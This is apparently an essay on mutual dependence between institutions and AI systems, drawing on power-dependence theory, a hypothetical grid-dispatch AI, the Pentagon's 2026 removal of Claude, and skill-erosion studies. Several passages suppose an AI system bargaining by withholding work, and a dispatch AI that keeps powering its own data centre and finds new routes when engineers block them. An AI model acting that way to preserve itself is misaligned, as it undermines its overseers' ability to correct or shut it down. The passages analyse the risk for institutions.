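# Mutual dependence between human institutions and autonomous AI systems, and how leverage shifts between them

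## What does it mean for institutions and AI systems to depend on each other?

Utilities, hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI). AI needs things that institutions supply or control, including electricity, chips, physical labour and legal permission to operate. Each side therefore has something the other needs, and could in principle withhold it. Sociologists and organisational researchers have studied such relationships since the 1960s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to institutions and AI.

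An electricity utility and the AI system that handles its dispatch can depend on each other. Dispatch is the minute-by-minute job of deciding which power plants run, and how hard, so that supply matches demand. The system is an AI operator, meaning it acts on the grid directly instead of advising a person who makes the decision. If it stops, the utility has to find people who can still do the work. The system runs in a data centre powered by the same grid, so a grid failure would stop it once its backup power ran out.

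The example goes somewhat beyond current practice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and poor audit trails hold back wider use. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools that help manage grid operations and support human operators in real time. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI has already cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

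### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that power belongs to a relationship and comes from what the other party needs. Calling a person or group "powerful" therefore means nothing until one says over whom, since the same person can dominate one acquaintance and defer to another.

The definition has two parts. The dependence of B on A rises with B's stake in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as B finds it easier to reach those goals elsewhere. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets the two equal, once in each direction:

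P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

Emerson's wording ("directly proportional", "inversely proportional") sounds more exact than it is. The paper specifies only the direction of each effect and leaves the precise function for research to determine.

Suppose a company supplies a utility's dispatch system, and the utility starts with forty trained dispatchers who could take the grid back within the hour. Over ten years they retire, and the utility hires nobody to replace them. The supplier now has much more power over the utility because the utility has lost its alternative, even though the supplier has done nothing and its software may be no better than before. Emerson counts the cost of using an alternative as part of dependence. For the utility, that is the switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing the supplier or returning to human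 operation.

Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not do, so years of smooth service are no evidence that the supplier lacks it. Emerson does not limit it to the matter that created the dependence. A utility that cannot run its grid without a supplier may give way on customer data, or on the price of electricity for the supplier's other data centres. Leverage is the usable part of this potential, the ability to change what another party does by withholding something it needs or making it worse off in some other way. How much a party can gain from its leverage also depends on what each side gets during a dispute (its disagreement point) and what it would get by leaving for good (its outside option).

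Emerson also distinguishes two ways the weaker party, B, can respond to its position. In what the paper calls cost reduction, B changes its values so that giving way to the stronger party, A, hurts less. A utility's managers might decide that human dispatch was an old-fashioned skill and no loss. They would feel better but be just as exposed to the next demand. B can instead change the dependence itself, and Emerson lists four ways to do this, two that lower B's dependence on A and two that raise A's dependence on B.

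### What makes one organisation depend on another

Emerson's theory grew out of research on small groups. Pfeffer and Salancik built on it to develop resource dependence theory, a theory of organisations, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). As Jaquette summarises their account in a set of university lectures, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, one organisation depends on another for a resource when the resource matters, the other organisation has discretion over who gets it, and few others can provide it.

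Importance has two components. Magnitude is the share of an organisation's inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for. Criticality is whether the organisation could carry on without the exchange. An exchange can be small in magnitude and still be critical. The fee for the dispatch system might be one per cent of the utility's spending, and the grid might still be unable to run for an hour without dispatch. Ranking the utility's suppliers by spending would therefore miss the one that could stop it from operating. Electricity is just as critical to the data centre, which cannot run without it.

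The supplier has much more discretion than the utility. Within the limits of its contract, it may be able to revoke access, hold back an update or decline to renew. Jaquette illustrates the utility's position with an electric company, which cannot simply refuse to sell electricity even though every organisation needs it. An ordinary duty to serve customers would likewise prevent the utility from vetoing the AI by withholding the electricity it runs on. The discretion lies with whoever can change the rules on who gets electricity, usually a regulator or a legislature, and a utility that wanted to use its electricity as leverage would first have to persuade them.

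The last condition, concentration of control, depends on what alternatives each side has. If only two companies sell dispatch systems that a grid regulator will accept, and installing either takes three years, the utility has almost no alternatives. The supplier may have several, such as moving its computing to a site on another grid or putting gas turbines beside the building. Its position would be worse if every utility within reach acted together, because a group can control an input just as a single firm can. An input is a chokepoint when one party or a united group controls it and the other side cannot get it elsewhere.

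Dependence is high only when all three conditions hold. The AI system cannot run without electricity, but this gives the utility little leverage because the utility has little discretion over the supply and the system's supplier can go elsewhere. The utility's need for dispatch meets all three conditions, so the utility depends more on the AI system than the system depends on the utility, even though neither could operate without the other.

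Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, point out that the theory's early tests on mergers and shared board members compared whole industries, and that a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. Some of the tactics the theory predicted, such as inviting a key supplier onto the board, had become rare by the 1990s. Its three conditions are still a good guide to where to look for dependence, but they provide no unit for measuring the utility's dependence.

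### The same imbalance at different stakes

Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, called resource dependence theory, as people commonly used it, "an appealing metaphor". They attributed part of the problem to the term "interdependence", which combined two different quantities, power imbalance and mutual dependence. Power imbalance is the difference between two parties' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum (Furnari, 2016, *Institutional fields as linked arenas*). Emerson had already defined both, as "power advantage" and "cohesion", but used the average rather than the sum for cohesion.

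Some invented figures, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how the two can move separately.

| Situation | Utility's dependence on supplier | Supplier's dependence on utility | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts forecasts, which dispatchers may ignore | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The AI runs dispatch, and the utility is the supplier's largest customer | 9 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| The AI runs dispatch, and the supplier has fifty other utilities | 9 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

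The supplier has the same advantage in the first two situations, but the consequences of a break differ. In the first, a break does little harm because the dispatchers go back to their old forecasts and the supplier loses a minor client. In the second, it could mean blackouts for one side and ruin for the other. Emerson thought that "the relation itself" might control people in so close a relationship. In the third situation, the imbalance rises from 2 to 8 because the supplier finds other customers, while nothing changes at the utility.

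Studies of companies suggest that the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance has practical consequences. Casciaro and Piskorski found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely among US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Davis and Cobb explain that a more powerful firm has little wish to merge with the firms that depend on it, because it would lose its advantage.

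Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large American carmakers dealt with their parts suppliers. A carmaker did worse when the supplier needed it more than it needed the supplier, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A supplier's advantage had no effect on the carmaker's results. High joint dependence improved those results, partly because the two firms worked together more and exchanged better information.

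Piskorski offers a possible explanation in work on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992. A stronger party takes a larger share of what an exchange produces, but the weaker party resents the terms and so trades less often. When both depend heavily on each other, the stronger party can lose more from the reduced trade than it gains from the larger share.

All three studies concern firms run by people, and the proposed mechanisms (trust, fairness and the habit of solving problems jointly) are human ones. These mechanisms plausibly also apply between a utility and its AI supplier, since both are firms run by people. However, a utility without human dispatchers cannot easily "trade less often" with the company that balances its grid, so the check that Piskorski describes may be weak when the imbalance between the two firms is worst. These data are not enough to determine whether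 anything similar holds between a utility and an AI system considered as a party in its own right.

### Who is on the other side

"The utility depends on the AI" can refer to three different parties, and what each could do with that dependence differs.

The first is the AI supplier, the company that provides and controls the system. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to AI products that keep long records of their users, and typically treat the firm that operates the product as the stronger partner. That is also the natural reading for the utility. To use its leverage, the supplier needs a technical means of withholding the service, enough freedom under contract and law to do so, and other income during the dispute. It also needs a demand that the utility can meet and a way to check that it has. Companies routinely make and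 carry out threats like this, and understanding them requires no new theory of AI.

The company's decisions depend on the people who control it. Pfeffer and Salancik, in Jaquette's summary, describe an organisation as a shifting set of coalitions with no goals of its own. Most influence goes to those who bring in resources that the organisation needs and cannot get elsewhere. At an AI supplier, those might be founders with voting control, investors who pay for computing, or a few researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. A government can also have this influence if it has the legal power to give the company orders.

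The distinction matters when these people want something that is against the company's interests. A controlling owner might cut off a utility over a political quarrel, at a loss to the company. To do this, the owner needs authority inside the firm and either staff who will carry out the instruction or a way to do it without them. Engineers who refuse can block the cutoff even if the company's contracts allow it.

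The last possible bargaining party is the AI system itself, though any account of it in that role rests on models and analogies. To bargain, the system would have to slow down or stop work unless some condition was met, and keep to that aim from one session to the next. Its copies would have to behave alike, since otherwise the utility could carry on with a copy that did the job. The supplier and the utility would also have to lack an easy way to retrain it, replace it or switch it off. While the supplier keeps that ability, the system depends on the supplier far more than on the utility, and any leverage its work creates goes mostly to the supplier.

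Emerson's definition is also difficult to apply to AI systems because it requires the dependent party to have a stake in some goal. A turbine stops without steam, but nobody would say that the boiler has power over it, because the turbine has nothing to lose. If an AI system is the same, then supplying its electricity gives the utility power over the people who want the system to run, but not over the system itself.

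Treating a system as having preferences here means claiming that some ranking of outcomes predicts what it does across many situations, including new ones. Suppose that during shortages the dispatch system keeps sending power to its own data centre, even when cutting that load would be cheaper and safer, and that it finds new ways to do so when engineers block the old ones. The utility could then predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it prefers to stay running, and could bargain or plan accordingly, without deciding whether the system feels or wants anything. If the pattern disappeared once someone corrected a wrong price in the data, the assumption would have been mistaken and the utility should drop it.

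Emerson's theory allows for this, since its actors can be groups, which have no single mind, and its goals include rewards "unconsciously obtained". It also requires any measure of power to refer to changes that one party's demands cause in another's conduct. For an AI system, that means checking whether its conduct changes when someone offers or withholds something, and ruling out more ordinary explanations for the change.

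One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's actions back to the data it had used and its reasons for acting. If a dispatch system began to favour one data centre, a utility without that information could not tell whether the cause was a software fault, an instruction from the supplier or a pattern in the system's own choices, so it would not know whether to call an engineer, a lawyer or the regulator.

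## How far do critical services rely on AI, and what does removing it cost?

The utility with no dispatchers left is hypothetical. Most critical services still leave most decisions to people, and their reliance on AI varies more by task than by industry. AI may advise a person who decides, prepare an action for a person to approve, or act alone and have people review the results afterwards. Losing an AI that only advises slows the work, but when an AI that acts alone is removed, the work goes undone until the institution finds a replacement.

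Services where a human approves the AI's actions are hard to place on this scale. An operator who reviews three proposed actions in a shift is making decisions, but approval is mostly a formality when the operator clicks through four hundred. A service that works the second way relies on AI about as much as one where the system acts alone.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

American infrastructure operators, most of them private companies, use AI at more than one of these levels. OpenMined's *moving fast doesnt have to break things* gives as examples dashboards added to a plant's supervisory control system, real-time load management and, most recently, groups of AI agents that help people make decisions. Staff use the supervisory control system to watch and operate pumps, valves and switches from a control room. The dashboards and agents advise staff, but the load management software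 presumably acts alone within limits set by engineers, since working in real time leaves little chance to approve each adjustment.

Electric utilities still use AI mostly for advice. The forecasting and maintenance tools they have adopted leave decisions to staff, as do the control-room tools the Department of Energy is funding. Water companies also use AI mostly for advice, for instance to find leaks or forecast demand. Their pumps have run on automatic controls for decades, but those controls follow fixed rules that an engineer can read and override.

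Telecommunications companies give software more freedom. Mobile networks retune their equipment and route traffic around faults automatically, because conditions change too fast for a person to approve each step. Engineers still plan the larger changes. Transport ranges from air traffic control, where human controllers instruct pilots, to driverless taxis, which carry passengers in several American cities.

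A bank's fraud model can block a card payment before any employee has seen it. That makes it an AI operator, but a customer can usually get its mistakes fixed with a phone call. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) use the same contrast to explain their concern about infrastructure. A faulty model at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, whereas a faulty AI-enabled control system at a utility could leave a town without power or water. Apart from driverless taxis, AI seems to act alone mainly where a single error does little harm and is easy to undo.

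Adoption figures are a poor measure of how far services rely on AI. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of US federal workers use AI or plan to. That figure includes people who have not started yet, and it counts someone who drafts emails with AI the same as someone whose office could not function without it. A survey of how long services could run with their AI switched off would be far more useful.

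It is easier to show that critical services are relying more on AI than to measure how much they rely on it now. The American Security Project notes that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers and federal agencies to build AI into their daily operations. Pendleton and colleagues write that AI "is becoming essential" to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. Utilities' experience so far doesn't support so strong a claim, since uneven results and poor audit trails have slowed their adoption of AI. But Pendleton and colleagues are mainly concerned with timing, and compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they are still struggling to contain.

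### Dependence in both directions

Pendleton and colleagues also describe how AI depends on critical services. It needs data centres, which need power and water, and it needs telecommunications to carry information in and out. AI therefore relies on the services that are starting to rely on it.

A utility and its AI system can depend on each other. If a storm brings down part of a grid, the utility may lose the AI system that plans its repairs when it needs it most, because the data centre has lost power or the phone network has failed. Running the system in another region helps if the connection survives. Whether a utility has this circular dependence depends on how the system is built and where it runs, so the utility can check in advance.

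A second problem arises when many utilities use the same AI supplier. One failure then reaches all of them, and they cannot lend each other working equipment or staff as they would after a local storm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues, in a report summarised in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), that AI is already interwoven with public and private services, so one attack could spread across several industries. The group also argues that the concentration of leading AI companies and computing in the United States leaves the country especially exposed. It wants the federal government to treat AI as critical infrastructure in its own right, which would make federal security resources available to the sector.

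Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned about this kind of concentration in a January 2024 paper on cloud companies, and they say several large cloud outages since then have confirmed their warning. They expect AI to increase the risk because it will gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse course.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of failures disrupted organizations including Microsoft 365, United and Delta airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reports that government officials said neither hostile governments nor criminal hackers were responsible. Attempts to repair security flaws that AI programs had found appear to have caused the failures. Companies probably installed the repairs before testing them properly because, once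 someone has found a flaw, an attacker might use it at any time until it is repaired.

In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, the AI commentator Gary Marcus (2026) reports that Microsoft's Outlook email service was down for something like 24 hours. He also describes being stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration had stopped flights nationwide, and renting a car for the last hours of the journey. One traveller's story is thin evidence about a whole country's fallbacks, but the rental car worked because driving doesn't depend on the airlines' or the aviation agency's computers, and the same reasoning applies to other fallbacks.

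AI contributed to these outages indirectly, by finding flaws faster than companies could safely repair them. No AI operator failed, so the outages are not evidence of how a grid or a hospital would cope without one. Nor was anyone using the disruption to demand something. An outage still gives some idea of a customer's disagreement point, because the customer has to manage with whatever is left, much as it would if a supplier withheld the service on purpose. But in an outage the supplier is trying to restore the service and most customers can wait, whereas a customer in a dispute with its supplier may have to replace that supplier.

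### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense removed Claude, the family of AI models made by Anthropic, from its classified systems in 2026. The case is unusually well documented, with public deadlines, a rough measure of progress and two court rulings.

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run inside the government's classified networks. It got there through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision…*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called this a mistake whether or not there had been a dispute.

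The US military used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage, help identify potential targets, and support research and intelligence gathering. These details come from the BBC, as cited in a Taiwanese news report, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). Claude seems to have had an advisory role in all of these tasks, with people making the decisions. It was still deeply embedded, and a former defence official told the BBC that removing it would be painful.

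Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic make its models available for all lawful uses. Anthropic kept two exceptions, refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that attack without human intervention. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, which might endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

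In a statement carried by Fortune's *pentagon officially defines anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon objected that the law and the military should determine what counts as an acceptable use, and that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

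Under "all lawful uses", government lawyers decide every future question about what the models may do, including questions no statute yet addresses. Anthropic's terms let the company keep a veto over two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Even if the military plans neither use, a defence department could reasonably object to that veto, and a company could reasonably want it if it thought the law was lagging behind the technology.

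Negotiations failed on 27 February 2026. About an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a post that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, according to the post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The formal designation followed in early March.

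Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its military work over to another provider, in the same post that said troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). Amodei said Anthropic wanted a smooth transition and did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat operations. The United States was then at war with Iran, and within a week of the announcement, American forces were reportedly still using Claude in the war despite the ban (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

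### How long the removal took

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo ordering units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News reported that the order covered key national security systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The memo also required contractors to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, which was narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

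Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo allowed exemptions only for activities that directly supported national security operations and only "where no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. The Pentagon was in effect asking its units to identify where they depended on Claude most, and conceding that some of them might have no substitute for it.

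A second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), restarted the March memo's 180-day period, moving the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The two memos were almost identical, except that the second omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His estimate of when the move could start doesn't conflict with the 180-day order, which concerns when the move ends.

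Alternatives were available on paper almost at once, but testing them took much longer. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). At the end of August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the addition long-anticipated.

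On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that all the work on Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence and targeting, had moved months earlier. It is unclear what the 90% measures. If it is the share of separate uses that had moved, the remaining 10% could include some of the most demanding ones, and the exemption rule gave units a reason to leave those until last.

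By 12 October, Pentagon officials had confirmed to the BBC that the department no longer used Anthropic's products, 吳 reports. Several sources told the BBC that Claude had remained in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. That is compatible with Michael's account if those uses were in the last tenth to be moved, but it would mean that some of the last work to move was wartime work. The evidence that the removal is complete comes from the department itself. If the department is right, removal took a little over seven months, about five or six weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed.

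### What it cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon has not given a total cost for the switch. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He may well be right, but he is not a neutral source, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the result. The newer ChatGPT had also benefited from months of extra development, so comparing it with an older Claude would not show what the military would have had if it had stayed with Anthropic.

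Another official told Vincent that using Claude at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Most of that gap would presumably have remained if Claude had been on the platform, so it is a poor measure of what the Pentagon lost.

Michael argued for using several suppliers because the leading model changes every month or even every week. By that reasoning, a rule that excludes one of the leading developers has a longer-lasting drawback, because it denies users the best model whenever that developer is ahead.

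This exit was fairly easy because Claude mostly advised, so people were still there to do the work. At least three rivals also made models good enough to test as replacements, and Anthropic said it would help with the handover. A utility replacing an AI operator might have none of these advantages, and it could not give itself another 180 days if the power supply was failing.

### Two courts and two answers

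Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" for the company's opinions on AI safety (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with the company.

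Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer may reject a supplier's terms and a supplier may refuse a customer's demands, but the government may not use its powers outside the transaction to punish a company for refusing and for criticising it in public.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

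In October, 17 former national security officials from both parties asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that the risk label was a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification. They also pointed out that Congress gave this court sole authority over such designations, so no other court can revisit the decision.

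The six-month phase-out bears on whether the security concern was a pretext, because it is odd that the military kept using Claude in a war if it was dangerous enough to justify a label meant for hostile foreign firms. The best reply is that the Pentagon may have feared that a supplier with its own conditions would fail it in some future crisis, rather than sabotage it. That risk is compatible with an orderly exit. But it explains the first designation better than it explains the order to every contractor to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

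### What each side could withhold

Anthropic withheld its agreement to the new terms. In principle, it could also have withheld support and updates while the military had no replacement for Claude. This was the larger threat because in February the Pentagon met all three conditions for dependence: Claude mattered to its operations, Anthropic had discretion over the terms, and no other model was installed on the classified networks.

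Anthropic publicly disclaimed that threat. Carrying it out in wartime would have confirmed the Pentagon's main accusation and might have frightened Anthropic's other customers. A supplier has less leverage than its customer's dependence would suggest if using that leverage would ruin the supplier's reputation for reliability.

The Pentagon could withhold its own business from Anthropic, but it probably had more leverage by threatening Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic needed that wider market most, and the government could partly close it. Many companies sell to both the military and the public, and if they had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, most would have little choice but to drop Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation before a planned public share offering.

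Hardly any other institution has that option. A hospital or water company in a dispute with its AI supplier can stop paying and look for another, but it cannot tell the supplier's other customers to leave. Ordinary institutions would therefore lack most of the leverage the Pentagon had when it left its supplier.

OpenAI's deal in February made the Pentagon's threat to leave Anthropic believable, because a successor had agreed to take over. The military's day-to-day need for Claude fell only as engineers moved each piece of work to rivals' systems. For months the Pentagon had an outside option that it could not yet use, and its disagreement point, meaning what it would get while the dispute continued, still depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

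The Pentagon changed suppliers but still did not get everything it had asked for. OpenAI at first accepted the demand for unrestricted use. Then, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under intense pressure from inside and outside the company, it added surveillance guardrails of the kind Anthropic had wanted. Competition helps a customer escape one company's terms, but it helps much less if staff and the public press every company for the same ones. If all the companies refuse the same use, they control it almost as firmly as a single supplier would.

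All of this concerns a government and its suppliers. Anthropic's executives set the conditions, and Claude's own preferences, if it has any, played no reported part. The military reportedly kept using Claude for seven months after blacklisting Anthropic, whereas a system bargaining for itself would have had to slow down or refuse work until it got a concession.

Judge Katsas came closest to describing an AI system as a party when he raised the fear that models could shut down unexpectedly, but he described only a possibility and traced it to constraints that a supplier had imposed. A shutdown in the middle of an operation would be just as harmful to a commander whatever its cause, though the cause would matter later to whoever had to prevent another. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT removes restrictions that only Anthropic has chosen, but switching suppliers wouldn't solve the problem if every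 supplier's models shared a tendency to stop work under certain conditions.

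## When does reliance on AI become hard to reverse?

The Pentagon could replace Claude in about seven months partly because its staff had kept doing the work that Claude helped with. Going back becomes harder once an institution hands the work itself to a machine. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains that automation takes over the routine parts of a job and leaves people to step in when it fails, but people stay good at the job by doing those routine parts. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) restates the argument that operators may therefore be unable to intervene properly when they are needed.

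At the utility with forty dispatchers, some retire, and those who stay get slower at balancing the grid because they now watch the software do it. Trainees would have little to practise on, and after some years nobody would be left to teach them. The utility also rewrites its procedures around the software, and may add so many small power sources that even the original forty dispatchers could not have balanced the grid themselves.

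Frimpong argues that procedures built around an AI system tend to outlast it, but the evidence for this is thin. Amazon developed a hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 and dropped it because it marked down women's applications. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill and then the software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm began using a specialised program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. The work is difficult because the country's accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently, and the mismatch grows for years if nobody reconciles the two. The program, conventional software rather than AI, did the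 calculations and produced a finished tax form.

The firm took sensible precautions by choosing a program that could explain its calculations and making one accountant responsible for keeping the others up to date with the rules. But the accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during training because the software already handled whatever had changed. The accountants stopped checking the reports, though they were still legally responsible for them. The program was so reliable that nothing happened to show them what they had forgotten.

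In 2015 managers dropped the program to simplify the firm's computer systems, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The colleague in charge of keeping up their knowledge left soon afterwards. An earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), reports that the accountants could not specify what the new system should do because they did not know everything the old one had done. The firm left out one function as a "luxury feature", not realizing that it allocated depreciation differences. "Only after a year we noticed that no allocations had been done," one accountant said.

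The firm did recover. Its accountants studied the regulations, wrote manuals, took courses and worked out the old program's logic from past reports, which they could still open. For the hardest cases they paid the program's supplier for advice, so the firm still needed the supplier after it stopped using the program.

This is a single case, and it rests on people's memories. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but according to the 2018 paper, only three had used both systems, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. The two papers disagree about whether the firm used the program for seven years or for more than ten. One of the three accountants had never done the work by hand, so she lacked training rather than having lost a skill.

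### Doctors working without the AI

Colonoscopy provides a more direct measurement. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of how well they do this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the tool on randomly scheduled days, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients.

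The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the study. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do most of their looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas, did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill to AI, adds that seasonal differences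 may have contributed to the result.

Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for both. Doctors also found about a fifth fewer adenomas per examination, the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, though this could have been due to chance. But they found no fewer advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous to miss.

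Even if the drop is real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers' explanation, quoted in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, is that doctors can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when the AI is off. Attention might return within weeks if a hospital removed the tool for good, but the study ended with the tool still in use, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have recovered.

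### What the experiments of 2026 measured

Most recent experiments give people AI briefly and then take it away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on fraction problems, some of them with AI for the first twelve. The AI group did better at first, but after losing the AI, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. In the first version of the experiment, people who could not do fractions could use the AI to pass the screening test, so the researchers designed a second version to address this flaw.

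In an Anthropic trial described by Scientific American, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, a skill they would need if the AI failed.

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal for how well they do without it later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did worse at mathematics afterwards than students who had none, while a version built to tutor them largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) let people ask for help with logic puzzles and varied the cost of a request. People asked more often when requests cost less, and those who asked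 did worse once help was gone. This may be because weaker solvers asked more, but the researchers also estimated each person's ability before and after, and found larger gains among those who had worked more of it out for themselves.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found in an experiment that people who had played a board game with AI help did about as well without it as people who had never had help. Those who explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of their turns did better, by 1.78 discs a game, and those who explained least did no worse than the comparison group. The AI users nevertheless rated their own unaided play more highly. Wu and colleagues similarly found that predictions based on how people performed with AI overestimated how they would perform alone. An institution is also likely to overestimate how well its staff would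 work without AI if it judges by how well they work with it.

These experiments mostly show people failing to learn something new over a short period, so they are better evidence about trainees than about dispatchers with twenty years' experience. The trainees may matter more to an institution that plans to operate for decades.

### Why going back is harder than adopting

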